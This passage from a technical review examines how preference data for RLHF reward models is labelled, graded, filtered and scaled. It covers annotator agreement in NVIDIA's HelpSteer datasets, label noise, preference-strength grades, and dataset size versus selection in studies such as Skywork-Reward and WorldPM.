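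Correcting the labels also seems to have mattered more than adding a margin. The team tuned chatbots with PPO and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The chatbots drifted quickly and erratically late in training when the reward model was the ordinary one or had only a margin, but they drifted steadily when the team had reversed or softened the doubtful labels in the reward model's training data. GPT-4 rated the chatbots trained with corrected labels above the ordinary one, clearly on harmful requests and less so on harmless ones.

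The estimate is useful for finding suspicious labels, but it doesn't measure what an annotator's grade does. The ten models were trained on choices without grades, so a large gap mainly means that the choice fits a pattern found throughout the dataset. A common spelling mistake could produce as large a gap as dangerous advice. Because the models shared the same data, they could also all learn the same bias. If most annotators favoured long answers, a careful annotator's choice of a short, correct one might look like an error, and reversing the label would remove a good judgement of a kind that was already rare in the dataset.

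### What a finer label adds

Liu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for training on grades and ties. They use the same soft-label loss as Apple, but require that each label, averaged over annotators, equal the share of people who prefer answer A.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. If annotators must choose a winner, 80 in 100 will choose A, which counts as 1, and the rest will choose B, which counts as 0. The average label is 0.8. Now suppose annotators can also call a tie, which counts as 0.5. If, for example, 60 choose A and 40 call it a tie, the average is still 0.8, but the variance of individual labels falls from 0.16 to 0.06.

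Replacing each tie with a coin flip turns the finer labels back into the coarser ones. The average stays the same, so the coarse label is the fine label with added noise. Liu and colleagues use this to show that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a type of model can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

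The proof doesn't establish how large the benefit is. It implies that the benefit shrinks as data grows, because coarse and fine labels give the same expected loss and, with unlimited comparisons, lead to the same reward model. This fits Meta's report of diminishing returns, although Meta used a margin, which the proof doesn't cover.

This is a strong condition. Liu and colleagues compare it to a contest in England where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but the average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Unlike pounds, however, "slightly better" has no common meaning among annotators, so Liu and colleagues suggest telling them it means that 75% of people would prefer the answer.

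With that instruction, annotators would be predicting a vote. Nearly everyone prefers the correct spelling of "sealed", so the misspelling pair should get the same top grade as the pair with dangerous advice. The labels would meet the condition but no longer record how much the difference matters. If annotators keep using "slightly better" for small differences, as Meta's and Apple's presumably did, the labels don't meet the condition and the proof doesn't apply.

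The team tested the idea without human annotators. It used a 27-billion-parameter reward model, which ranked first on RewardBench at the time, to estimate a preference probability for each pair in a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs. It drew labels with two, three or five options from these probabilities, so the condition held by design. The team then trained two small models, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, five times on each kind of label. The table gives their average accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

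| Labels | Llama, 1 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five grades | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties, and going from three options to five added at most 0.8 points. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all the results for each model were within 0.7 points of one another, which is close to the variation between runs. The large gains on RewardBench may partly be due to finer labels carrying more information from the 27-billion-parameter model that produced them, which was unusually good at RewardBench. Human annotators' grades would be noisier and might help much less.

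Liu and colleagues also varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, both models' accuracy on held-out pairs was just over a point higher than with no ties. RewardBench results varied without a clear trend. Training failed when every pair was a tie, because a reward model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

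In this experiment, replacing some wins with ties did little harm and may have helped, which is evidence against discarding near-ties the way Anthropic and Meta did. But the simulated ties were pairs of answers that a model scored about equally. A human annotator's weakest grade can also mean that both answers were terrible, or that the annotator couldn't tell which was right, and a target of 50% would train the reward model to score such answers as equally good.

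## How consistently annotators grade strength in multi-turn datasets (2024–2025)

Margins, weights and soft labels work as intended only if different annotators mean roughly the same thing by a grade. Checking this requires more than one judgement per pair. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and its 2025 successor usually have three to five independent judgements for each pair. In the earlier dataset, the raw grades agreed only moderately. NVIDIA also published much higher agreement figures for both datasets, but those cover only the pairs left after it removed the worst disagreements.

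### Six grades and no tie

For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI first rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then compared the two answers on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better) and wrote their reasons. Wang and colleagues left out 0, which would have meant a tie, to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences.

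A seventh option, "neither response is valid", was for pairs in which both responses were too bad for either to win. In the guidelines' example, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One answer was 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day. Anthropic's middle buttons had covered both pairs like this and ordinary ties, so a separate option makes the weakest grades easier to interpret.

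The guidelines also defined each grade. "Slightly better" was for answers that were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, which fits the misspelling pair. "Much better" was for cases where one answer was correct and the other wasn't, as with the dangerous rice advice. If two answers seemed equal in every other way, annotators had to prefer the shorter one. A tie could therefore appear in the data as three votes for the shorter answer, and a reward model can't distinguish this rule from a real preference for brevity.

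Weak preferences also seem to have depended on the order of the responses. Response 2 won 41.6% of pairs and response 1 won 36.5%. Most of that difference came from the "slightly better" grades, which response 2 received in 18.5% of pairs and response 1 in 14.8%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but an order effect would also appear mainly in pairs where annotators had little other reason to choose.

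The written reasons averaged about four sentences. A language model classified 61% of them as discussing correctness and 24% as discussing length. Some annotators wrote that the two answers were equal, although the scale had no option for a tie. The reasons are useful for checking individual grades, but they may not reveal everything that influenced a choice. The annotators had read guidelines listing the qualities that should count, so someone swayed by a confident tone might still have written about accuracy.

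### Agreement before and after filtering

Weighted kappa for the raw grades was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then cleaned the data in two steps.

First, they kept the three grades closest to one another for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points. For example, if four annotators give −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is dropped. This step removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843.

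Next, they averaged the three grades and rounded the result to a whole number. For example, grades of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0. Pairs that rounded to 0 made up 22% of those remaining. Dropping them raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

Removing disagreements always raises agreement, so these filters would raise it even if the grades were meaningless. The table shows how the same two steps would change the kappa of three annotators who chose among the six grades at random.

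| Stage | Three people clicking at random | HelpSteer2-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | 0 | 0.489 |
| After dropping wide spreads | 0.83 | 0.843 |
| After dropping averages of 0 | 0.86 | 0.878 |

NVIDIA's annotators clearly did not rate at random. Their raw kappa was well above 0, and if three annotators had rated at random, the first filtering step would have removed 72% of pairs. However, the figures after filtering provide almost no evidence that the ratings weren't random.

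The first step is also weaker when more people grade a pair. With five annotators, at least three grades must favour the same answer, and grades on the same side of the scale span at most 2 points, so the filter can never drop the pair. Grades of −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3 would become 2 ("better"), even though two of the five annotators thought the other answer was much better.

After both steps, the remaining grades for each pair all favour the same answer. Mixed sets pass the first step only if they consist of −1s and 1s, and the second step removes these because their averages are too close to 0. This filtering gives a reward model clean examples, but the remaining data no longer shows how often people disagree about which answer is better.

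Zhang and colleagues studied the individual HelpSteer2 ratings before filtering and found that in 15% of pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The figure for MultiPref was 11%. Many of these disagreements can be sincere. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Someone who wanted a quick opinion and someone who wanted a list of things to consider could both have graded carefully and chosen different answers. Filtering out such pairs removes some careless grades, but also evidence about where users' wishes differ.

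Averaging several annotators' grades also makes them more reliable, without discarding any pairs. If we treat the raw kappa of 0.489 as the reliability of one person's grade, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.74 for the average of three people's grades and 0.83 for five. The formula assumes that annotators' errors are independent, and averaging can't correct a bias they share, such as a preference for long answers.

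### Comparing directly and subtracting ratings

HelpSteer2's annotators both rated and compared the answers, so the dataset allows a fairer test of the two methods than a comparison of different datasets. Kappa was 0.489 for the direct comparisons, while Zhang and colleagues found 0.389 for grades calculated by subtracting one answer's helpfulness rating from the other's. Agreement was higher for direct comparison, but Zhang and colleagues also merged the rating differences into fewer grades and included some pairs that NVIDIA had left out, so the choice of method may explain only part of the gap.

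The two measures mostly rank pairs alike. Averaged over annotators, the direct grade and the difference in helpfulness correlated at 0.90. Some of this agreement is expected, since the same people gave both judgements in one sitting and would have wanted to be consistent.

When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture differences too fine for a five-point rating, which is probably true of many pairs. But some of the consistency could have come from the rule about preferring the shorter answer, because annotators who see no difference but follow the rule will all make the same choice.

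### Specialists and regenerated conversations

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's next dataset, which has 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. It kept the previous dataset's six grades and cleaning method, except that the published data includes pairs whose grades average 0. One vote for "neither response is valid" was now enough to remove a pair. Annotators for science and engineering questions needed a relevant degree, those for code needed work experience in software engineering, and those for other languages had to be fluent in them. Translated supplied the annotators for the multilingual part, and Scale AI supplied the rest.

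| Data | Pairs | Messages in the context | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of averaged grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 3.2 | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| Science and engineering | 4,918 | 3.6 | 0.894 | 2.06 |
| Code | 8,857 | 3.7 | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 4.0 | 0.857 | 1.70 |
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 3.5 | 0.890 | 1.95 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, including averages of 0 | 9,125 | 2.8 | 0.843 | 1.72 |

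The 2025 paper lists a kappa of 0.878 for the 9,125 older pairs, but according to the 2024 paper, that figure belongs to the smaller set that excludes pairs with an average grade of 0. The kappa for all 9,125 pairs is 0.843. Every kappa in the table was calculated after filtering, so none measures how well two annotators' raw grades agree.

The lower multilingual kappa doesn't necessarily mean that those annotators disagreed more. Kappa measures disagreement relative to what chance would produce, which is smaller when grades cover less of the scale, as the multilingual grades do. The average squared difference between two annotators' grades, calculated from the published standard deviations, was about 0.9 in both the general and the multilingual data.

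The context is the conversation before the two answers. It averaged 3.5 messages, so there was usually little more than one exchange before the final prompt. Llama 2's average of 3.9 turns covered whole dialogues and counted a message and its reply as one turn, so those conversations were much longer.

The user messages came from real conversations with ChatGPT. NVIDIA didn't want any ChatGPT text in its dataset, even in the context, so it replaced the earlier answers with ones written by other models. Annotators saw only the replacements and judged only the last answer.

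This can produce conversations that don't quite fit together. Suppose ChatGPT had told a user that cooked rice keeps for four days, and the user asked, "Why four and not seven?" If the new version of the first answer is "about three days", the follow-up makes no sense. Wang and colleagues inspected around a hundred conversations by hand and judged such problems rare. They suggest that a few might help a chatbot learn to handle confused users better. Annotators had instructions to judge how well the final answer dealt with the mismatch.

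In the live conversations that Bai and colleagues collected, the worker compared two answers at every step and replied to the chosen one. If that answer was unclear, the worker might ask what it meant, and the next comparison could train the reward model to recognize a good clarification. Regenerated conversations contain such exchanges only when the new answer happens to have the same fault as the old one.

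Fixed conversations also allow several people to grade the same pair, which makes it possible to measure agreement. Each comparison can come from a different conversation, which adds variety.

In both designs, each grade describes a single answer in its context, so it can't show that a problem started with an earlier answer. Neither design shows how the conversation would have continued after the rejected answer. A chatbot could learn from such data to give good individual replies without learning, for instance, when asking a question early would save the user several messages.

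### Different grading habits, or different answers?

The averaged grades in the general, science and code data have two peaks, near "better" on either side, while the multilingual grades have one peak near 0. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgements, while Translated's annotators hedged more often. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, and two models' answers to an easy question tend to differ less. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when chatbots were weaker and users may have asked them simpler questions in other languages.

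Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI's annotators also graded HelpSteer2-Preference, and those grades peak near 0. The code prompts came from ShareGPT too, yet the code grades have two peaks. Scale AI may have changed how it trained annotators between the projects, and answers about code may differ more sharply because one program works and the other doesn't. Having both vendors grade the same pairs would separate grading habits from real differences between the answers.

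NVIDIA's guidelines also changed between the datasets. In 2025, they tied each grade to the gap between the two helpfulness ratings: 0 to 1 for "slightly better", 1 to 2 for "better", and 2 or more for "much better". This makes grades more comparable between annotators, but the ranges overlap, so a gap of 1 can be "slightly better" or "better". One vendor's annotators could therefore give stronger grades than the other's while both follow the guidelines.

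No annotator could choose 0, so an average of 0 means that annotators disagreed about which answer was slightly better. Some pairs in the peak near 0 will be near-ties, but on others annotators may have had clear, mild preferences that differed.

If the vendors' habits differ, treating the grades as fixed units in training will carry the difference into the reward model. Suppose Scale AI's annotators call a difference in quality "better" and Translated's call the same difference "slightly better". NVIDIA's scaled loss would give the first pair twice the weight of the second, and Apple's soft labels would set target reward gaps of 1.73 and 1.10. A reward model can easily distinguish English from Korean, so it could learn smaller reward gaps between Korean answers. Reinforcement learning would then push the chatbot less strongly towards good answers in Korean. This follows from the formulas,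 but the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

A developer has to know why the multilingual grades differ from the others to choose the right correction. Stretching them to match the others would fix a difference that came from annotators' habits, but it would exaggerate small differences if the multilingual answers really were closer in quality.

### Other scales and conversation designs

Other open datasets record preferences in quite different ways.

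| Dataset | What people record | People per item | How the conversation develops |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | One of six grades, with no tie | 3 to 5 | Fixed, with regenerated earlier answers |
| MultiPref | A slight or clear preference, or a tie | 4 | Fixed prompt with two answers |
| OpenAssistant | A ranking of two or more replies | Several | A tree with several branches |
| PRISM | A separate score from 1 to 100 for each answer | 1 | Live, continuing with the favourite model |
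| Community Alignment | A choice of one answer from four | Usually 1, but at least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Two to four rounds, with the annotator writing the later prompts |

MultiPref lets annotators mark a tie. *ResponseRank* (2025), which tests a method of learning preference strength, reports that 26% of MultiPref's annotations were ties, excluding very long answers. On a scale with no tie option, like NVIDIA's, these would all have become slight preferences, some in opposite directions. Each MultiPref pair is graded by two annotators with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers, so the dataset can also be used to compare expert and non-expert grading.

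In OpenAssistant, volunteers wrote both sides of most conversations. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a tree in which a message can have several replies, each of which can lead to a different continuation. The conversation can continue even from a reply that people ranked lower, which avoids one weakness of live comparisons. But different volunteers may write successive messages, so a follow-up doesn't necessarily show what the original questioner wanted next.

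Several volunteers ranked the replies to each message, and the team merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third person ranks them B, A, C, then A beats B by two votes to one, and both beat C by three to zero. The method accepts the most lopsided results first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Strength is the number of votes, and the final ranking keeps only the order. The volunteers also rated the quality of messages on a five-point scale, but they did not grade how much better one reply was than another.

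PRISM has the finest scale, with scores from 1 to 100. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered a participant's first message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Participants didn't see the numerical score, so that they wouldn't anchor later scores to it. The highest-scoring model then supplied two answers at each later turn. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, counting a participant's message and all the answers to it as one turn.

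Kirk and colleagues chose scores partly because scores can be converted into rankings, but not the reverse. Scores also record how strongly someone preferred an answer and whether all the answers were bad. They accepted that rating is harder work, which makes each person's scores noisier, and that scores are less comparable between people than rankings, since one person's 80 may be another's 60. When they used the scores to rank the models, they treated small differences as ties, with a threshold of 5 points.

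The design also made scores closer together after the first turn, because both answers then came from the same model. A reward model trained on these score differences could wrongly learn that later answers matter less. Llama 2's graded data had a similar problem when successive versions of the chatbot became more alike.

Who takes part can change how models rank. Kirk and colleagues used the same method to rank models on PRISM data and on votes from the public site Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM, while some smaller open models ranked higher. PRISM steered many participants towards personal values and controversial subjects, while Arena visitors asked for more help with tasks such as coding. PRISM also limited answers to about 50 words, so the difference could come from the questions or the format as well as from the people.

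Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, has far more comparisons than the other four. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds are in languages other than English. In a February 2026 revision, the team still called it the largest multilingual, multi-turn preference dataset.

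Some prompts were judged by at least ten people, so the share of votes for an answer can provide a rough estimate of how reliably people prefer it. If 70% of people prefer an answer, a group of ten will give it anywhere from five to nine votes about 92% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 5–5 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0, and a 9–1 split to a gap of 2.2.

The team also changed how the answers were written. Across 21 models, sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. For Community Alignment, Meta used that method for three of the four opening answers, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama answer. When a question is about grief, an annotator who strongly prefers a religious response can now choose one, whereas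 an annotator comparing two similar secular responses would probably have recorded a slight preference.

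## Larger datasets against better-chosen ones (2024–2026)

A developer with a budget for preference data can buy more comparisons or spend more on choosing and checking each one. Bai and colleagues' formula and Llama 2's rising curve supported buying more, because accuracy kept climbing as the data grew. But in 2024, reward models trained on tens of thousands of selected pairs scored higher on RewardBench than models trained on hundreds of thousands of other pairs. A year later, two teams reported large gains from training on 15 million and 26 million pairs.

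### Four datasets, two kinds of test

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured how adding comparisons affected reward models, using four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. These were Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming data; UltraFeedback, in which language models wrote and ranked the answers; Chatbot Arena votes with the ties removed; and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. The team dropped examples longer than 512 tokens, which would have removed many of the longer conversations. It then trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on growing portions of each dataset.

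On held-out pairs from the same dataset, accuracy rose with more data, but larger models gained less from each doubling. SafeRLHF had the highest average gain, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling depending on the model. Accuracy levelled off much sooner on Anthropic's data, where 10% to 25% of the data was enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy, compared with at least half for SafeRLHF.

More data often made no difference to RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback gave the best results on ordinary chat at every size, Anthropic's data on reasoning, and SafeRLHF on safety. Ten thousand examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from Anthropic's data, presumably on the safety questions.

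### Why more pairs can fail to help

Wrong labels make each new pair less informative. If 30% of the labels in a dataset are randomly reversed, each comparison between two closely matched answers carries only 16% as much information about the reward gap, since (1 − 2 × 0.3)² is 0.16. A developer would need about six times as many comparisons to estimate the gap equally well.

Shen and colleagues tried this by reversing 30% of the training labels. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, and the team concluded that all four datasets tolerate noise very well. That percentage overstates tolerance, because a model that guesses is still right 50% of the time. If the original accuracy was 65%, guessing would keep 77% of it. The worst result, 79% for a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data, may therefore be little better than guessing. The models trained on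 UltraFeedback kept at least 93%, which is much stronger evidence of tolerance.

The reversed labels also pushed the predictions towards 50%. If 73% of people prefer an answer, reversing 30% of the labels reduces its share of the votes to 59%, and the best-fitting gap between the two answers' reward scores falls from 1.0 to 0.37. The preferred answer still scores higher, so accuracy barely changes, but reinforcement learning would be using a much smaller difference in reward.

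A mismatch between the annotators' tastes and the test can explain why a reward model would do worse with a larger dataset than with a smaller one. Random mistakes slow learning down but don't explain this. Suppose a reward model learns from its first 10,000 comparisons that correct answers usually win. The next 100,000 may mostly teach it that these annotators also like long answers. Its accuracy will keep rising on held-out pairs from the same annotators but fall on a test in which the long answer contains the mistake.

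Shen and colleagues didn't separate the two causes, and both probably contributed. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides other evidence of bad labels in Anthropic's data. It reports the Fudan team's ten-model experiment, in which the two-fifths of the pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength were useless or harmful to train on. If other reward models respond the same way, those pairs make the dataset larger but no more useful for training.

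Many of the pairs in Anthropic's data also contain two very similar answers. To test whether this was another reason for the data's quick saturation, Shen and colleagues trained on pairs with dissimilar wording. This often helped the smallest model, but made little difference at 1 billion parameters and above.

### Small datasets at the top of RewardBench

HelpSteer2, a very small dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, contributed to NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scored 92.2 on RewardBench, one of the strongest results in mid-2024. Removing pairs where the chosen answer wasn't rated more helpful than the other leaves 7,221. The model had 340 billion parameters and learned from several separate ratings of each answer, so its score isn't evidence of what a reward model can learn from 7,000 plain comparisons.

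Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, ran a better test by training the same models on datasets of different sizes. The team, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, started with about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and cut them to about 80,000. They compared both versions with a popular collection of about 700,000 pairs assembled by another group. The table gives the scores on RewardBench.

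| Training data | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Another group's collection, 700,000 pairs | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork's sources before filtering, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork's selection, 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| The same without overlapping prompts, 77,000 pairs | 93.1 | 94.3 |

The 27-billion-parameter model ranked first on RewardBench. Most of the improvement came from changing the data sources, although the paper presents the result as evidence that quality matters more than quantity. Switching from the other group's collection to Skywork's unfiltered sources added 4.9 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger one. Discarding almost four-fifths of those pairs then added only 0.7 and 1.2 points, respectively.

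With the change of sources, the smaller model gained most on the harder chat questions, where its score rose from 67.3 to 84.5. Many of those questions pair a good answer with one that looks good but has a subtle flaw. One of Skywork's sources, OffsetBias, consists of about 8,500 pairs built in much the same way. The smaller model's score on ordinary chat fell from 98.0 to 94.6.

Liu and colleagues selected the pairs with a series of practical rules:

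- For the largest source, language models had written both the prompts and the answers, and another reward model had scored them. The team kept the top 30% of pairs about mathematics and about code, and the top 10% of the rest, ranked by the average score of the two answers.
- It lowered the scores of answers from smaller models by hand, because the scoring model seemed to overrate them.
- For safety, it kept only adversarial pairs that an early version of its reward model already judged correctly. Including all the adversarial pairs had damaged the model's judgement elsewhere.

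People had judged only about 17% of the pairs that remained after this selection. The result is therefore mainly evidence about how to choose AI-labelled data, and weaker evidence about how many human comparisons a developer needs. None of the selection rules used a human grade of preference strength.

The team also tried seven alternatives to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, including two that apply the same fixed margin to every pair. The ordinary loss scored highest, at 93.8, while the two fixed-margin losses scored 93.3 and 92.3. A single margin for all pairs contains no information about which preferences are strong, so this result doesn't count against margins based on annotators' grades.

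### What RewardBench missed

RewardBench's maintainers warned the Skywork team that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with the test. They suspected that the Llama model that generated those prompts had been trained on the originals. Skywork removed the matching pairs from that source and retrained, and the overall scores rose by about half a point. Overlap therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the result, although the team also used a validation set to decide when to stop retraining, which may have raised the scores. The collection of 700,000 pairs had over 15,000 matching prompts.

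A more serious problem is that a high score on RewardBench is weak evidence that a model will do well on other tests. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer tests. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the newer tests rose, fell or stayed flat. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the leaderboard provided much less independent evidence than the number of models suggested.

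RM-Bench, a newer test, varies the style of the answers separately from their content. In its hardest setting, style favours the wrong answer. The retrained 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which scored 94.3 on RewardBench, picked the right answer only 42.1% of the time in that setting, worse than random guessing.

### Keeping the pairs with the widest gaps

Researchers can also make a small dataset by discarding pairs from a larger one according to the reward gap. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model on Anthropic's data. They sorted the pairs by reward gap, kept those with the widest gaps (between 40% and 90% of the pairs), and trained a new reward model on them. Removing the pairs with the smallest gaps also makes the remaining gaps more alike.

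To check what the gap measured, the team had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half of them, and it agreed with the human label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the narrowest gaps, it agreed with the human label less than half the time.

The team then tuned three chatbots with PPO. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4 preferred the chatbots' answers to the ones Anthropic's annotators had chosen.

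| Chatbot | All the data | Best random subset | Best subset by gap | Share kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |

Each subset figure is the best result from several subset sizes, which favours the subsets over the full data. Random selection had the same advantage but still lost by 6 to 9 points, so the pairs with the widest gaps do seem to have been more useful. Win rates generally fell when the team kept less than half the data. Lin and colleagues suspect that the model learned an oversimplified preference from the remaining pairs.

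The new reward models were about as accurate as the old ones on held-out pairs, but they had higher calibrated accuracy, the paper's term for the average probability a model assigns to the chosen answer. That number rises whenever a model spreads its scores more widely, even if it ranks the chosen answer higher no more often. Wider spread may itself have helped PPO, for the reasons Razin and colleagues give, and a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have missed the improvement.

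The paper's mathematical argument is less convincing than its experiment. The paper compares the loss from a single label with the expected loss if many people had judged the pair. For one pair, the difference is (1 − P) × gap, where P is the share of people who prefer the chosen answer. The paper averages the two factors separately and concludes that a high, consistent P makes the error small. But it calculates P from the gap, so the factors aren't independent. Multiplying them for each pair gives an error of 0 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at a gap of 1.0 and 0.14 at a gap of 3.0, so by this measure near-ties are the least harmful pairs in the dataset.

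The method also ignores the direction of the gap, so a pair ranks equally high whether the reward model gives the much higher score to the chosen answer or the rejected one. The Fudan team's method keeps the sign, so it can identify pairs where the rejected answer scores much higher as probable mistakes.

### Fifteen million votes from a public forum

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on size alone because the source and type of label stayed the same throughout, unlike in Meta's weekly batches. The team, from Alibaba and Fudan University, built about 15 million pairs of answers from votes on Stack Exchange. It trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, using each pair only once. The effect of adding pairs depended on the kind of test.

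| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting flaws | A well-written answer with an inserted factual error | All three models improved steadily |
| Questions with a correct answer | Mathematics, programming, science | Only the largest model improved on all of them |
| Matters of taste | Votes from Chatbot Arena, HelpSteer2 ratings | No model kept improving, and some results got worse |

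On questions with a correct answer, the smallest model improved on none of the six tests. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the hardest. A small reward model may therefore show no benefit from extra data that a larger one could use. By contrast, Shen and colleagues found that larger models gained less per doubling, but they measured this on held-out pairs from the same dataset, where small models have easier patterns left to learn.

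Wang and colleagues blame style for the results on matters of taste. Early in training, the reward model judged 82% of forum pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. With more data, it improved on the second group without losing accuracy on the first. It therefore relied less on length, while voters on Chatbot Arena still tended to favor longer answers.

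This can't be the whole explanation. After the team adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on Arena votes, but more training data still didn't help. The adjustment hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, where more data didn't help either. People on a technical forum may value different things from people chatting with an AI.

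The forum votes also roughly measure preference strength, because one answer may lead another by a single vote or by dozens. The team trained separate 7-billion-parameter models on leads of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes. They concluded that the size of the lead doesn't matter, although the scores varied. The model trained on the narrowest leads scored lower than the one trained on the widest on RewardBench (79.9 against 85.2) but higher on RM-Bench (75.2 against 71.1). Votes also depend on how many people read a question, so a lead of 11 on a popular page may reflect a weaker preference than a lead of 2 on an obscure one.

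Training on forum votes was most useful as preparation for training on ordinary preference data. The team trained the 72-billion-parameter model on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the forum stage beforehand. The table gives style-adjusted accuracy, first without the forum stage and then with it.

| Later dataset | Pairs | Arena votes | Choosing correct code | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
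| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8 → 66.7 | 60.8 → 69.3 | 69.4 → 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 69.6 → 68.4 |
| RLHFlow collection | 800,000 | 68.1 → 68.9 | 72.2 → 73.5 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The head start on code was 8.5 points with 7,000 later pairs but only 1.3 with 800,000. This extends Askell and colleagues' 2021 finding that public votes help most when a developer has few comparisons of its own. The table also shows that the larger dataset lowered accuracy on harmlessness by about nine points, although it raised accuracy on votes and code.

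### Filtering tens of millions of pairs

Skywork's second project combined scale with selection. The team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and used 26 million of them to train its main reward models. People could check only a tiny fraction, so the team built a process that spread their judgements across the rest:

1. Language models describe each pair in a first pool. They note the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good answer would need.
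2. People check a small set of pairs with the help of these notes. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trains a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tests it on the ones people checked.
4. Wherever the reward model is wrong or unsure, the system looks for similar pairs in the pool. It retrieves eight for each wrong prediction, three for a correct prediction made with 73% confidence, and one at 95%.
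5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked examples in front of them. The process then returns to step 3.

Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. To filter the tens of millions that remained, the team trained another reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. The team kept a pair if its label agreed with that model and with either the main reward model or the language models.

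The new 8-billion-parameter reward model and the smaller of the 2024 Skywork models both started from the same Llama 3.1 chatbot, so they are fairly comparable.

| Test | 2024 model, 77,000 pairs | 2025 model, 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 92.8 |
| RM-Bench, hardest setting | 49.3 | 86.5 |
| Votes from Chatbot Arena | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| Average of seven tests | 69.1 | 85.8 |

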